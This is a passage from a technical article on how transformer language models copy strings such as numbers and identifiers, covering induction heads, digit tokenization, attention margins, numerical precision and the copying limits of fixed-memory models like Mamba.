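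In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model the attention patterns it lacked. They studied checkpoints saved while training Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. The prompt ran from 1 to 9, started again at 1 and stopped at 8, so the correct next token was 9. All ten runs learned the task at the two largest sizes, but some smaller models never did.

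When a model did learn the task, the probability of 9 jumped between two consecutive checkpoints, just as some heads developed previous-token and copying patterns. Baherwani and colleagues imposed the later checkpoint's attention patterns on the earlier one. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement, and the effect was spread over several heads. A model could also predict the 9 by counting, so the task is a weaker test of copying than a random string.

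### Copying tokens and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which match and copy token by token, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. For example, a tokenizer may split "waxwing" into w|ax|wing. When a model is about to copy the word, a token induction head attends to the next token to be copied, while a concept induction head attends to the end of the word, where the model tends to store information about the whole word.

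Feucht and colleagues identified token-copying and concept-copying heads by their effects on the output. They took each head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence of random tokens and inserted it into a prompt where the first copy had been replaced with other tokens. If this raised the probability of the next token in the sequence, the head got a high token-copying score. For the concept-copying score, they used multi-token names and measured the probability of the second token when the model was about to write the first. A head that raises this probability is probably carrying more than one token. The two rankings had little overlap in the Llama models, and heads that scored high on one measure did not tend to score high on the other in any of the four models studied.

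They then disabled the highest-ranked heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text. The models had to copy or translate lists of ten items, with 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama 2 7B, disabling the concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying word for word. Disabling the token heads destroyed its ability to copy nonsense items but left translation largely intact. The model could still copy lists of English words with either kind disabled, because the other kind was enough.

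A model without its token heads often paraphrases when asked to copy text, but an identifier can't be paraphrased. With 32 of these heads disabled, Llama 2 7B kept the meaning of a long sentence but changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out a phrase. Llama 3 8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line expression.

A model therefore seems able to copy a random identifier only by the token route. A concept head passes on a representation that training has associated with a word, and the model can use it to regenerate the word's tokens or its translation. Training has formed no such representation for the fragment 9|d|15 in a new UUID, so the model has to copy it token by token.

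Feucht and colleagues' experiments mostly support this inference. Llama 2 7B failed to copy nonsense without its token heads, even though its concept heads still worked. Some heads did raise the probability of the random token two positions ahead, which suggests that they can carry a little information about arbitrary pairs. But in all four models, the strongest such effect was at most a third as large as the strongest effect for names.

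The separation is less clean in OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. In OLMo, disabling the concept heads also reduced accuracy on nonsense items, and the two sets of heads overlapped more than in the Llama models. In Pythia, disabling the token heads also reduced performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation for this, but they note that Pythia's training was much shorter and suggest that its two routes may be partly fused. "Only the token route" therefore describes the Llama models well, but is less accurate for the other two.

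The nonsense items also differ from identifiers because they were shuffled tokens from real documents, such as "comes look", and many were meaningful words by themselves. The score counted only the first token of each item. An experiment with whole hashes, scored by exact match, would be a more direct test. It might also show whether concept heads help with the occasional meaningful fragment, such as a year or the letters "face".

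### What attention patterns cannot establish

Identifying a copying head requires knowing both where it attends and what it writes. A plot of the attention weights a(t, j) shows only where it attends, so a head that attends to the right source token at every step may still not cause the copy.

Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attend to the same token an induction head would, but lower its logit. These heads have high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, so a plot of attention alone would not distinguish them from heads that copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, another head had a higher prefix-matching score than a literal copying head (0.85 against 0.75) but a much lower copying score (0.20 against 0.89). The head with the lower copying score helped with translation on ordinary text.

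Prefix matching can appear even when training does not directly reward copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) studies a training method, called HAPAX, that removes this reward, and finds that prefix matching weakens but does not disappear. Information about the previous token is also useful for other tasks, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads may pick it up. In a further experiment, inserting this information from a partly trained model into an untrained one slightly raised the untrained model's highest prefix-matching score, from 0.076 to 0.122.

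A head that attends to the right token and copies it may still have little effect on the output. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978 for the top heads of eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Disabling the top head clearly reduced copying in some models, including OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but the effect was weak or not statistically significant in the GPT-2 models, despite their high scores. In Pythia-70M, disabling the feed-forward network (which processes each position separately) in the same layer lowered the study's copying measure by 2.16, while disabling the head lowered it by 1.41.

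A head may still contribute to copying even if disabling it has little effect. Olsson and colleagues warn that if two heads do the same job, the model may get by with either one, so disabling them one at a time will make both look unimportant. Their evidence that induction heads drive the use of earlier text is causal for small models, where they disabled heads individually, but mainly correlational for large ones.

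## What digit chunking does to copy errors

Digit chunking, the rule by which a tokenizer groups consecutive digits, should affect how often models miscopy numbers. An induction head that matches only the last token can go wrong whenever that token occurs more than once in the source. In a long number, this happens constantly if each token is one digit, since there are only ten such tokens, and rarely if each is three digits, since there are a thousand. A short calculation gives the size of the effect for an idealised model, but researchers have done little to test it.

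### How often a context recurs by chance

Suppose a random generator produces a source of L tokens, picking each one independently and with equal probability from V symbols. The model has just copied n tokens and has to find where they stand in the source. The source contains L − n + 1 runs of n consecutive tokens. One of them is the right one, which leaves L − n others. Each of these matches only if all n tokens agree, which has probability 1/Vⁿ. The expected number of rival matches is therefore

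R = (L − n) / Vⁿ.

Overlapping runs don't change the result, because each one still matches with probability 1/Vⁿ, and expected values add even when the events depend on one another.

| Source | Tokens | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 digits, one per token | 40 | 3.9 | 0.38 | 0.037 |
| 40 digits, groups of three | 14 | 0.013 | 0.00001 | almost zero |
| 1,000 digits, one per token | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 |
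| 1,000 digits, groups of three | 334 | 0.33 | 0.0003 | almost zero |

In a 40-digit number, a head that matches one single-digit token finds 3.9 rivals on average. If it spreads its attention evenly over all the matches, the right place gets about a quarter of the weight. With groups of three, the same head meets a rival only about once in 77 steps. (The true figure is slightly lower still, because the last group has only one digit and can't match a full group.)

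Three single-digit tokens carry as much information as one three-digit token, so a head that matches three single digits is almost as safe, with 0.037 rivals on average. That is still about three times as many as with grouping, because a three-digit fragment can start at any digit, while a group can start only at every third one. Grouping therefore helps mainly by giving the simplest kind of induction head, which matches only one token, a three-digit context. It helps much less when a model's heads already match several tokens.

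These are averages per step, and a single wrong step makes the copy wrong. For whole strings, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove in *Repeat After Me* that the probability of a uniform random string containing any run of n tokens twice is below L²/Vⁿ. For 40 single digits and n = 3, this bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1. But the string has 38 three-digit runs, which form 703 pairs, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching, so about half of all 40-digit numbers contain some three-digit run twice. A head has to match five single digits to bring the share of numbers with a repeat below 1 per cent. With digits grouped in threes, matching one token is ambiguous in about 7.5 per cent of these numbers, and matching two tokens is almost never ambiguous.

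The formula's most doubtful assumption is that all tokens are equally likely. If they aren't, the sum of their squared probabilities replaces 1/V, and this is always larger for the same V. For example, GPT-4's pattern splits a SHA-256 hash into about 35 pieces. About 15 of these are runs of letters, most of them a single letter from a to f. After the model writes a lone e, a one-token head would find about 1.5 other lone e's in the same hash. Grouping digits in threes therefore protects a hash from copy errors much less than it protects a decimal number.

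The formula also counts only rivals in the source. The part of the copy already written adds about 50% more, averaged over the whole copy, and other identifiers in the prompt add more still. But a rival does no harm if the token after it happens to be the correct one, which is the case one time in ten for single digits. The calculation applies only to context-based copying, because a model that kept track of its place in the source wouldn't need to match anything.

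### What short and long tokens should cost

Long tokens have fewer rivals, which is an argument for using them. The number of steps, the size of each error and the position of the cuts also matter, and they don't all favor the same token length. The effects described below are predicted from the copying mechanism, not measured.

Copying a 40-digit number takes 40 steps with single-digit tokens and 14 with groups of three. If the error rate were one in a thousand per token in both cases, the model would copy 96.1 per cent of the numbers correctly with single digits and 98.6 per cent with groups. But there is no reason to expect equal error rates, since each group carries three times as much information as a digit. The two methods produce the same share of exact copies when the error rate per group is about 2.9 times the rate per digit.

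If a model replaces a three-digit group with a random wrong one, an average of 2.7 digits will be wrong. Exact-match accuracy counts the string as one failure whether one digit is wrong or three, but per-character accuracy falls further with each wrong digit, which makes the grouped model look worse. A study that reports only per-character accuracy could therefore favour the single-digit model even if both models returned the same number of usable identifiers.

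Long tokens are also rarer in training. In long random numbers, each of the ten single-digit tokens would occur about 300 times as often as each three-digit token. A model therefore sees far fewer examples of copying 013 than of copying 0. How much this matters depends on how well the model generalises from one number token to another.

The most serious problem with grouping digits is that the groups in the output can differ from those in the source, as with the phone number that loses its country code. Single-digit tokens avoid this problem.

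The two rules should also produce different copy errors. A model that follows a rival match continues from the wrong place, so it skips or repeats part of the source. That part can be any length with single-digit tokens, but with groups of three its length should nearly always be a multiple of three digits, and the first wrong digit should fall inside the first group copied from the wrong place.

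GPT-2 splits digit strings into chunks of irregular length, which causes both sets of problems. The short tokens again create competing matches that the model could copy from, while the longer ones can still change when a neighbouring character does. Because the chunk lengths vary, the model also can't rely on a simple rule for where the next token should end.

### Experiments that change the tokenizer

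No published experiment seems to have varied only the tokenizer and measured how accurately models copy long random strings. Several similar experiments measure other tasks or change more than the tokenizer.

The nearest comparison is in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), which tests ways of encoding numbers. Its models include a subword model and a single-digit model, each trained on 10 billion tokens. Some tasks require the model to return numbers from the prompt. The subword model scored 0.997 and the single-digit model 1.000 at picking the smallest or largest number, and they scored 0.999 and 0.998 at sorting. The gap was much larger on multiplication, where they scored 0.564 and 0.964.

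This suggests that the choice of tokens matters much more for calculating a number than for reproducing one, although both models were so close to perfect that the tasks could hardly have revealed a difference. Sorting also requires comparing numbers as well as copying them. In a further experiment with harder tasks in the training mix, the single-digit model's sorting accuracy was between 0.897 and 0.927, but those figures don't separate miscopied numbers from numbers in the wrong order.

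Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, isolated the tokenizer's effect more carefully, but for arithmetic. They trained models with 0.1, 0.9 and 3 billion parameters from scratch, using tokens of one, two or three digits, always split at the same place values. Each model learned a single task from numbers of one to eight digits. In the 0.9-billion-parameter models, one-digit tokens gave the best results on integer addition, decimal addition and integer multiplication, and their advantage was larger on numbers longer than those in training. The difference was smaller in bigger models, but longer tokens were never clearly better.

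The same paper also tests digit retrieval, where a model must return the i-th digit of a number. GPT-4o scored about 20 per cent on numbers of 61 to 100 digits, where guessing would score 10 per cent. The model has to find the digit by its position, because the prompt gives no neighbouring digits to match, so a model can fail this test and still copy the whole number correctly. The test also compares finished models, which differ in much more than their tokenizers.

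Another of its tasks, choosing the larger of two decimals, does involve copying, because the answer is one of the numbers in the prompt. For the longest numbers, answers typically missed the correct length by 30 to 60 digits. Yang and colleagues conclude that producing the right length was the main difficulty. But choosing the wrong number would also change the length, so the result doesn't give a rate of copy errors.

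In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order so that carries ran in the direction of writing. Each number was either one token or three, and they set this separately for the input and the output. This separation matters for copying because reading and writing could fail for different reasons.

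| Input | Output | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| three tokens | three tokens | 1.000 |
| three tokens | one token | 0.989 |
| one token | three tokens | 0.986 |
| one token | one token | 0.853 |

The paper attributes the difference to the output. Models that wrote the same kind of token had similar training curves, which supports this. The paper's probes, simple classifiers that predict digits from a model's internal activations, support it too. They could recover only the next digit when a model was about to write a single digit, but all three digits when it was about to write a whole number. The accuracies above are less clear evidence. They come from each model's best checkpoints, and at least in those, the input mattered too. Among the models that wrote whole numbers, splitting the input raised accuracy from 0.853 to 0.989.

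The result suggests that long output tokens should be hard to copy only when the source doesn't already contain them, though the experiment didn't test this. If 578 is a single token in both the source and the output, a model can copy it whole without identifying its digits. But when the source splits it into 5, 7 and 8, the model must combine three digits in one step to write 578 as a single token.

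Two larger collections of models were built to isolate the tokenizer's effect, but no copying results appear to exist for either. *TokSuite* offers 14 models with the same architecture and initial weights, each with a different existing tokenizer, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, GPT-4o and Qwen 3. Its benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions with changes such as spelling errors. *TokEval* reports that measures of how tokenizers handle digits correlate with task accuracy. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) reanalysed 85 of the *TokEval* models on grammar, mathematics and programming tests. They found that scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as between repeated runs, so small differences between these models are weak evidence of a tokenizer effect.

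### Why finished models can't answer the question

Giving GPT-2, Llama and GPT-4 the same hundred account numbers to copy would not isolate the effect of their tokenizers, because the models differ in other ways that could also affect copying. GPT-2 dates from 2019, has at most 1.5 billion parameters and adds a learned vector for each absolute position. Llama models are mostly larger, were trained on far more text and use rotary positional encoding, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size or architecture.

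Positional encoding alone can make a large difference to copying accuracy. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters, using the same tokens for all of them. Every model learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly, but accuracy on longer strings depended heavily on the positional encoding. Someone comparing two of these models without knowing their encodings might easily have attributed the difference to another cause.

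Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only about 10 per cent reported how the models tokenized numbers, and 69 per cent compared models that tokenize numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

### Singh and Strouse's commas

Singh and Strouse added commas to numbers to switch the digit grouping from left-to-right to right-to-left without changing the model. They tested OpenAI's 2023 models on addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, after eight worked examples. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent for GPT-4.

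Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, so the familiarity of commas in large numbers doesn't seem to explain the gain. The extra tokens also didn't help by giving the model more steps in which to calculate. Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't recover the gain, and separators that preserved the left-to-right groups often made results worse. In some of those cases, the model seemed to "correct" the unusual format by adding zeros to the end of a number, which is a misreading of the input rather than a mistake in addition.

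The errors showed why the grouping mattered. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the answer has one digit more than the numbers above it. Grouping from the left gives

830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36,

so the groups in the answer cover different place values from those in the question. On problems of this kind, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25 per cent of the time. When it gave a wrong answer of the correct length, the first three digits were always right and the fourth, which begins the second output token, was always wrong. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers, grouping from the left did about as well as grouping from the right. The number of carries made no clear difference.

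The effect was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and smaller still in GPT-4's June 2023 version, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models can better overcome an awkward tokenization. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it assumes that Turbo was smaller than GPT-4, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. These models are more than two years old, so their accuracies don't show how current ones perform.

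Later work has also found that tokenization affects arithmetic, but some errors occur under every tokenization rule. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which split numbers into single digits, and Llama 3 8B, which splits them into groups of up to three. All three did much worse as the number of summands grew. The single-digit models behaved as if they checked only the next digit for a carry. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on the last digits, and the models often chose wrongly in such cases. A method that checked only the next digit, and guessed when that wasn't enough, would get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time, and Gemma got it right 97.12 per cent of the time.

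### How much of this applies to copying

Copying involves no carries, so the lookahead errors have no counterpart in it. Nearly all the errors that remained in Singh and Strouse's experiment once the lengths matched were off by one in the last digit of a token, and these have no counterpart in copying either. More generally, addition requires the model to line up two numbers by place value, whereas an ordinary copy starts where the source starts and has the same groups, so grouping from the left or the right makes no difference to it.

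The problem of digits that have moved to different groups does carry over. Singh and Strouse tested this almost directly by having GPT-3.5 read a problem without commas, repeat it with commas and then solve it. To repeat 8302080 as 8,302,080, the model had to turn 830|208|0 into 8|302|080. With enough worked examples, it did nearly as well as when the problem had commas from the start. A miscopied number would almost always lead to a wrong sum, so the model must have regrouped most of the numbers correctly. But these numbers had at most nine digits, so the result doesn't show that a model could regroup a hundred digits.

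Regrouping requires the model to know which digits its tokens contain. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. A linear probe could recover the last digit of whole-number tokens below 1,000 almost perfectly from GPT-2's representations of them. The digits in a longer number may be harder to recover. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, attached a calculator module to Llama 3.1 8B and had significant problems when it had to align digits from the right. They attribute these problems to the model's three-digit groups, and aligning from the left solved them.

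Models also cope fairly well with unusual token boundaries in ordinary tasks. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split prompts into tokens at random places instead of the tokenizer's usual ones. Averaged over its benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4 per cent of its performance, Llama 3.1 87.7 per cent and OLMo 2 73.1 per cent. With one character per token, all three kept less of it. The models still wrote their answers in normal tokens, so they didn't depend on repeating the tokens they had read. However, a model can often answer a question despite misreading a word, while copying an identifier requires every character to be correct.

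*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) reports copy errors in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, whose tokenizer uses groups of one to three digits. Sah built arithmetic circuits into the model's weights and found that the model could miscopy its own answer when the digits arrived as separate tokens, for instance turning 64 into 6.4. This happened in 5 of 19 regressions. It is direct evidence that changing how digits are split into tokens can cause copy errors, but it comes from very few cases in a heavily modified model.

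For plain copies, by contrast, long tokens probably now have only a small advantage. The transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained copied 50-letter strings perfectly, although a head that matches on one token would find about 1.9 competing matches per step. The leading models that Guo and colleagues tested rarely fail on random text. If digit chunking still causes copy errors in strong models, they are most likely to occur in numbers whose digits are grouped differently in the source and the copy.

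### The experiment that would settle it

Singh and Strouse called it the "gold experiment" to train the same architecture on the same data and change only how the tokenizer treats numbers. Four versions would cover the main cases: single digits, groups of three from the left, groups of three from the right, and irregular merges. All four should have the same vocabulary, including every token of one to three digits, even if some versions never use most of those tokens. Otherwise the models would differ in size, like those in *TokEval*, which range from 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters. Each version needs several training runs to show how much results vary by chance.

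Comparing digit chunking schemes requires training a separate version of the model from scratch for each one. When Yang and colleagues changed the tokenization of an already trained Llama 3.1 8B, its performance dropped substantially, so testing a retrofitted model would mainly measure the damage from the change.

Singh and Strouse also pointed out that longer tokens hold more text, so models trained on equal numbers of tokens are trained on different amounts of text. In *TokSuite*, which fixed the number of tokens, one model was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and another on 471. This difference nearly disappears if the tokenizers differ only in how they split digits, because digits make up a small part of ordinary text. It would still be sensible to run the comparison once with equal text and once with equal tokens.

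The test should use fresh random numbers of 10 to 1,000 digits and score exact match on the finished string. Loss per token is unsuitable because the tokens differ between tokenizers. Bits per byte, the usual substitute, isn't neutral either. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it ranks some tokenizers above others even when the models are untrained.

Three sets of numbers would separate the possible causes. The model copies the first set unchanged. In the second, which it also copies, a fragment such as 415 occurs twice, once as a complete group and once across a group boundary, so it repeats for the single-digit model but not for the grouped ones. In the third, the model has to leave out the first digit of each number. If chance repeats cause errors, the single-digit model should do worse on the second set than on the first, and its errors should come just after the repeated fragment. If regrouping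 causes them, the model that groups from the left should do worse on the third set, while the single-digit model's accuracy should barely change. The model that groups from the right provides a check, since it should make many more errors when leaving out the last digit than when leaving out the first.

Running *TokSuite*'s released models on the same three sets would be an easy first step. Their tokenizers differ in many ways besides how they split digits, so the results couldn't isolate the effect of digit chunking, but they would show whether copy errors differ enough between models to justify training new ones.

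## How many keys and how much text one retrieval step can handle

When a model copies a 40-digit number from a long prompt, every token in the prompt competes for attention, including those unrelated to the number. A retrieval step can fail for four reasons, all of which people loosely call a lack of capacity. There may be too many positions for the softmax to concentrate on one. Some positions may have keys almost identical to the right one. The computer's numerical precision may be too low to distinguish two different prompts. Or the model may no longer hold the source at all, because it compresses everything it reads into a fixed-size memory.

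### The margin a softmax needs

Suppose a head compares its query with n positions. The correct position scores m more than each of the others, which all score the same, so m is the logit margin. The softmax gives the correct position the weight

w = eᵐ / (eᵐ + n − 1).

Solving for m gives the margin that a chosen weight requires:

m = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w)).

| Positions | Margin for 90 per cent of the attention | Margin for 99 per cent |
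|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 18.4 |

Making the prompt ten times longer raises the required margin by only 2.3. But if a head's margin stays the same, the share of attention on the correct position falls quickly as the prompt grows. With a margin of 9.1, the correct position gets 90 per cent of the attention among 1,000 positions and about 8 per cent among 100,000.

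A model can copy a digit correctly with only 8 per cent of its attention on the right position. If the source consists of hexadecimal digits and the other 92 per cent is spread evenly over all 16 of them, the wrong positions favour no particular digit. The correct digit still has the highest logit, but by a smaller margin. If full attention would put it 10 logits ahead of the other 15, then 8 per cent puts it about 0.8 ahead. Greedy decoding would still choose it every time, but sampled decoding would choose it only about 13 per cent of the time. Thinly spread attention should therefore cause errors in sampled copies well before it causes them in greedy ones, at least if nothing else in the model favours a wrong digit.

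### Near twins as rival keys

The formula treats all competing positions alike, but a near-duplicate of the correct one competes much more strongly than an unrelated word. If a head compares the last five tokens and adds 2 to a position's score for each match, the correct position scores 10 and one with no matches scores 0. When the other 999 of 1,000 positions have no matches, the correct one gets 96 per cent of the attention.

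If the text also contains a near twin that agrees on four of the five tokens, the twin scores 8, and the correct position leads it by 2 instead of 10. The correct position's share falls to 85 per cent, and the twin gets 11 per cent. With ten such twins, the correct position gets 42 per cent, which is less than the twins' combined share. A twin that agrees on all five tokens ties with the correct position, and increasing the weight per token cannot separate them.

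A long prompt of ordinary prose may therefore be easier to copy from than a short table of similar identifiers. In this example, one near twin with a margin of 2 takes more attention than the 998 unrelated positions combined. The head needs a margin of only 2.2 to hold a single twin to 10 per cent of the attention, but that margin has to come from the few tokens that differ.

Two version-7 UUIDs from the same second usually share their first eight digits, so those digits alone don't identify which UUID a model is copying. The model has to match further back, to the text before the UUID, or keep track of the record some other way. If the source has "customer Alvarez:" before the identifier and the copy has only "id:", the preceding tokens may not match at all.

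### How much margin trained models have

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention must eventually spread out in ordinary transformers. If δ is the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores, no position can get more than

e^δ / n

of the attention. As long as δ stays below some fixed limit, this share tends to zero as n grows. The proof then shows that such a limit exists in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and softmax attention over the whole input. Each layer can only average and transform the numbers it receives, so the queries and keys can't become arbitrarily large, however long the prompt.

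Deployed models meet most of these assumptions. They have finite vocabularies and continuous layers, and rotary positional encoding rotates queries and keys without lengthening them. Layers that attend only to a recent window are an exception, because n stops growing once the window is full. More important, the theorem guarantees only that a head will lose focus at some prompt length, which depends on δ and may be far longer than any prompt the model accepts.

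Veličković and colleagues measured δ, the spread between a head's highest and lowest attention scores, by feeding a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's open models. It ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across the heads of Gemma 2B (average 5.69) and from 0.09 to 32.74 across those of Gemma 7B (average 5.82). For one position among 4,000 to get 90 per cent of the attention, its score must be 10.5 higher than the others. A Gemma 2B head with the average spread could give one position at most about 7 per cent, and only if every other position had the lowest score. Under the same condition, the Gemma 2B head with the widest spread could give it 99.8 per cent, or 96 per cent among 100,000 positions.

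A model needs only a few sharp heads to copy, so the averages are less worrying than they look. However, δ measures the gap between the highest and lowest scores, while copying depends on the gap between the highest and the next highest, which can be much smaller. The figures also come from one ordinary file rather than a copying task. They show that some heads have enough range for long prompts, but not that the copying heads use it.

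The same paper shows attention spreading out in a small trained model. A network with one attention head was trained on sets of up to 16 items to find the largest item and report one of its features. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent on 16 items, 81.3 per cent on 256, 53.8 per cent on 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on 16,384. Veličković and colleagues attribute the decline to the softmax. But the accuracies don't separate the effect of having more items from the effect of having the largest items closer together. The items were always drawn at random from the same distribution, so the two largest were usually closer in larger sets.

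The researchers sharpened attention by lowering the softmax temperature (the number that divides the scores) when attention was too diffuse, which raised accuracy on 1,024 items from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent. Sharpening can't help much when a wrong item has the highest score, since it then strengthens the error. Other researchers have proposed multiplying the scores by the logarithm of n, which removes the fixed limit on δ. A margin of c becomes c ln n, and the correct position gets an attention weight of nᶜ / (nᶜ + n − 1), which approaches 1 as n grows for any c above 1.

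### When rounding erases a difference

Rounding can erase the result of a retrieval step even when the attention head attends to the right tokens. Many language models store numbers in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. For example, if a head averages 600 tokens that each have the value 1, changing one token to 0 lowers the average to 0.9983. bf16 rounds this to 1, so the change is lost.

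Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove a more general version of this for one kind of prompt. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. As the sequences grow, the model's final representations of the two become arbitrarily close, an effect the researchers call representational collapse. Once the difference is too small for the number format to express, the model must give both prompts the same answer, even if one contains 500 ones and the other 501.

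Gemma 7B showed signs of this collapse. For a sequence of only ones, the difference between the two representations was close to the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. Random digits delayed the collapse, though the difference still shrank with length. When the model had to copy a long row of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations distinct.

Google's Gemini 1.5 also failed on long repetitive sequences. When it was asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. It did better when the zero came first, when the prompt included a warning that the digit might not be a 1, and when ones and zeros alternated. Barbero and colleagues explain the advantage of the first position by noting that later tokens in a transformer can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, so an early token has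 many more paths to the final position. Their analysis treats the attention weights as fixed and gives only an upper limit on each token's influence. Because the answer was a single digit at a known place, the test is weak evidence about copying a whole string.

The proof of collapse makes two assumptions that matter for identifiers. One is that the sequences differ only by a repeated final token, which is hardly ever true of two UUIDs. Barbero and colleagues give a counterexample with 1010… and 0101…, whose attention patterns stay clearly different at any length. The other is that positional information fades to zero with distance. Rotary encoding doesn't generally satisfy this assumption, because it rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on distance, and this rotation doesn't fade. Low precision, by contrast, is standard in deployed models, and some operators reduce precision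 further to save memory. The result is a reason for caution with long runs of one character, which proofs from 2026 treat in more detail, but a weak reason to expect errors in a random hash.

### How two layers can copy a very long string

Despite these limits, a small transformer can copy very long strings. Jelassi and colleagues prove this by constructing a two-layer transformer that works like an induction head but matches on n tokens at once.

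Each head in the first layer attends equally to a fixed number of the most recent tokens and no others, so it returns their average. Subtracting multiples of these averages isolates single tokens. For instance, three times the average of the last three tokens, minus twice the average of the last two, leaves the third-last token. The first layer can therefore store, at every position, the token there, the n tokens before it, and the latest n tokens including it. The second layer has one head and no positional encoding. It compares the latest n tokens of the copy with the n tokens stored before each position in the source, then copies the token at the matching position. At the start of the copy there aren't yet n tokens to match, so the network finds the first n source tokens by markers for their positions.

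The construction copies perfectly as long as no run of n tokens occurs twice in the source. By the bound given earlier, matching 8 tokens keeps the risk of a repeat below 1 per cent in a random number of 1,000 digits, and matching 14 does the same for a million digits. The size of the network is proportional to n, so it grows only with the logarithm of the number's length.

The proof also has to deal with near twins, and it does so by brute force. The correct position scores n, but a rival that differs in one token is only guaranteed to score less than n − 1/d, where d is the number of components in each token's vector. With 1,000 possible tokens, d is 12 and the guaranteed gap is 1/12. The construction therefore multiplies all the scores by

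d ln(2K/ε),

where K is an upper limit on the number of positions and ε is the share of attention that may go astray. The gap becomes ln(2K/ε), which for a million positions and ε = 0.1 is 16.8, slightly more than the 16.0 in the table above. To get there, the network has to multiply its scores by about 200. It can do this because its builders chose the weights. Nothing guarantees that training will produce weights so large, and Veličković and colleagues argue that it tends not to.

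Trained models seem to learn something similar. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters, and built the construction's windowed heads into one of them. That model copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly, although its training context held only 420 tokens. They then copied a run of letters over another part of each test string, so that the run occurred twice. Repeats of up to four letters barely affected accuracy, but repeats of five or more lowered it. On ordinary random strings, the model also did about as well as an ideal program that matches on five tokens.

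This is much more direct evidence of multi-token matching than high accuracy alone, but it doesn't establish that language models match on five tokens. The researchers tried between two and ten windowed heads, and the best model, with six, could easily isolate about six recent tokens, so the limit may come from this design. A model with another positional encoding, trained on years' worth of text, might match on more tokens or fewer.

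### Models with a fixed memory

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the prompt. Other models, such as the older LSTM and the more recent Mamba, read the text token by token and update a state of fixed size. They need less computation on long prompts, but Jelassi and colleagues show that they can't copy arbitrarily long strings.

Everything the model writes after reading the source depends on its state at that point. If the state can take S different values, the model can write at most S different copies. There are Dᴸ possible strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so the model copies at most a share

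S / Dᴸ

of them correctly. To copy even half of them, its state needs at least L log₂ D − 1 bits. For a thousand SHA-256 hashes, that is about 256,000 bits.

This limit leaves ample room for a single identifier. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has 32,000 bits, enough for 125 such hashes in principle. In practice, the models failed well before their memory was full, because storing arbitrary strings is hard to learn. To learn to copy random strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed ten times as many examples as transformers. For strings of up to 300 letters, it needed about a hundred times as many, and the LSTM didn't learn the task at all. After Mamba and the LSTM had learned to copy up to 50 letters, their accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer.

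Jelassi and colleagues found the same gap when they compared pretrained Pythia transformers of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters with Mamba models of similar sizes, all trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. The smallest Pythia copied passages of web text better than the largest Mamba. When the words were shuffled, the largest Mamba failed on every passage of 300 tokens. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters copied random letters correctly nearly every time.

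In another test, the prompt was a phone book with entries such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", followed by two worked examples and a request for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba model, which was about seven times its size. Seventy phone numbers hold at most about 2,300 random bits. The names need storage too, but a simple shortage of bits doesn't seem likely to explain Mamba's worse result.

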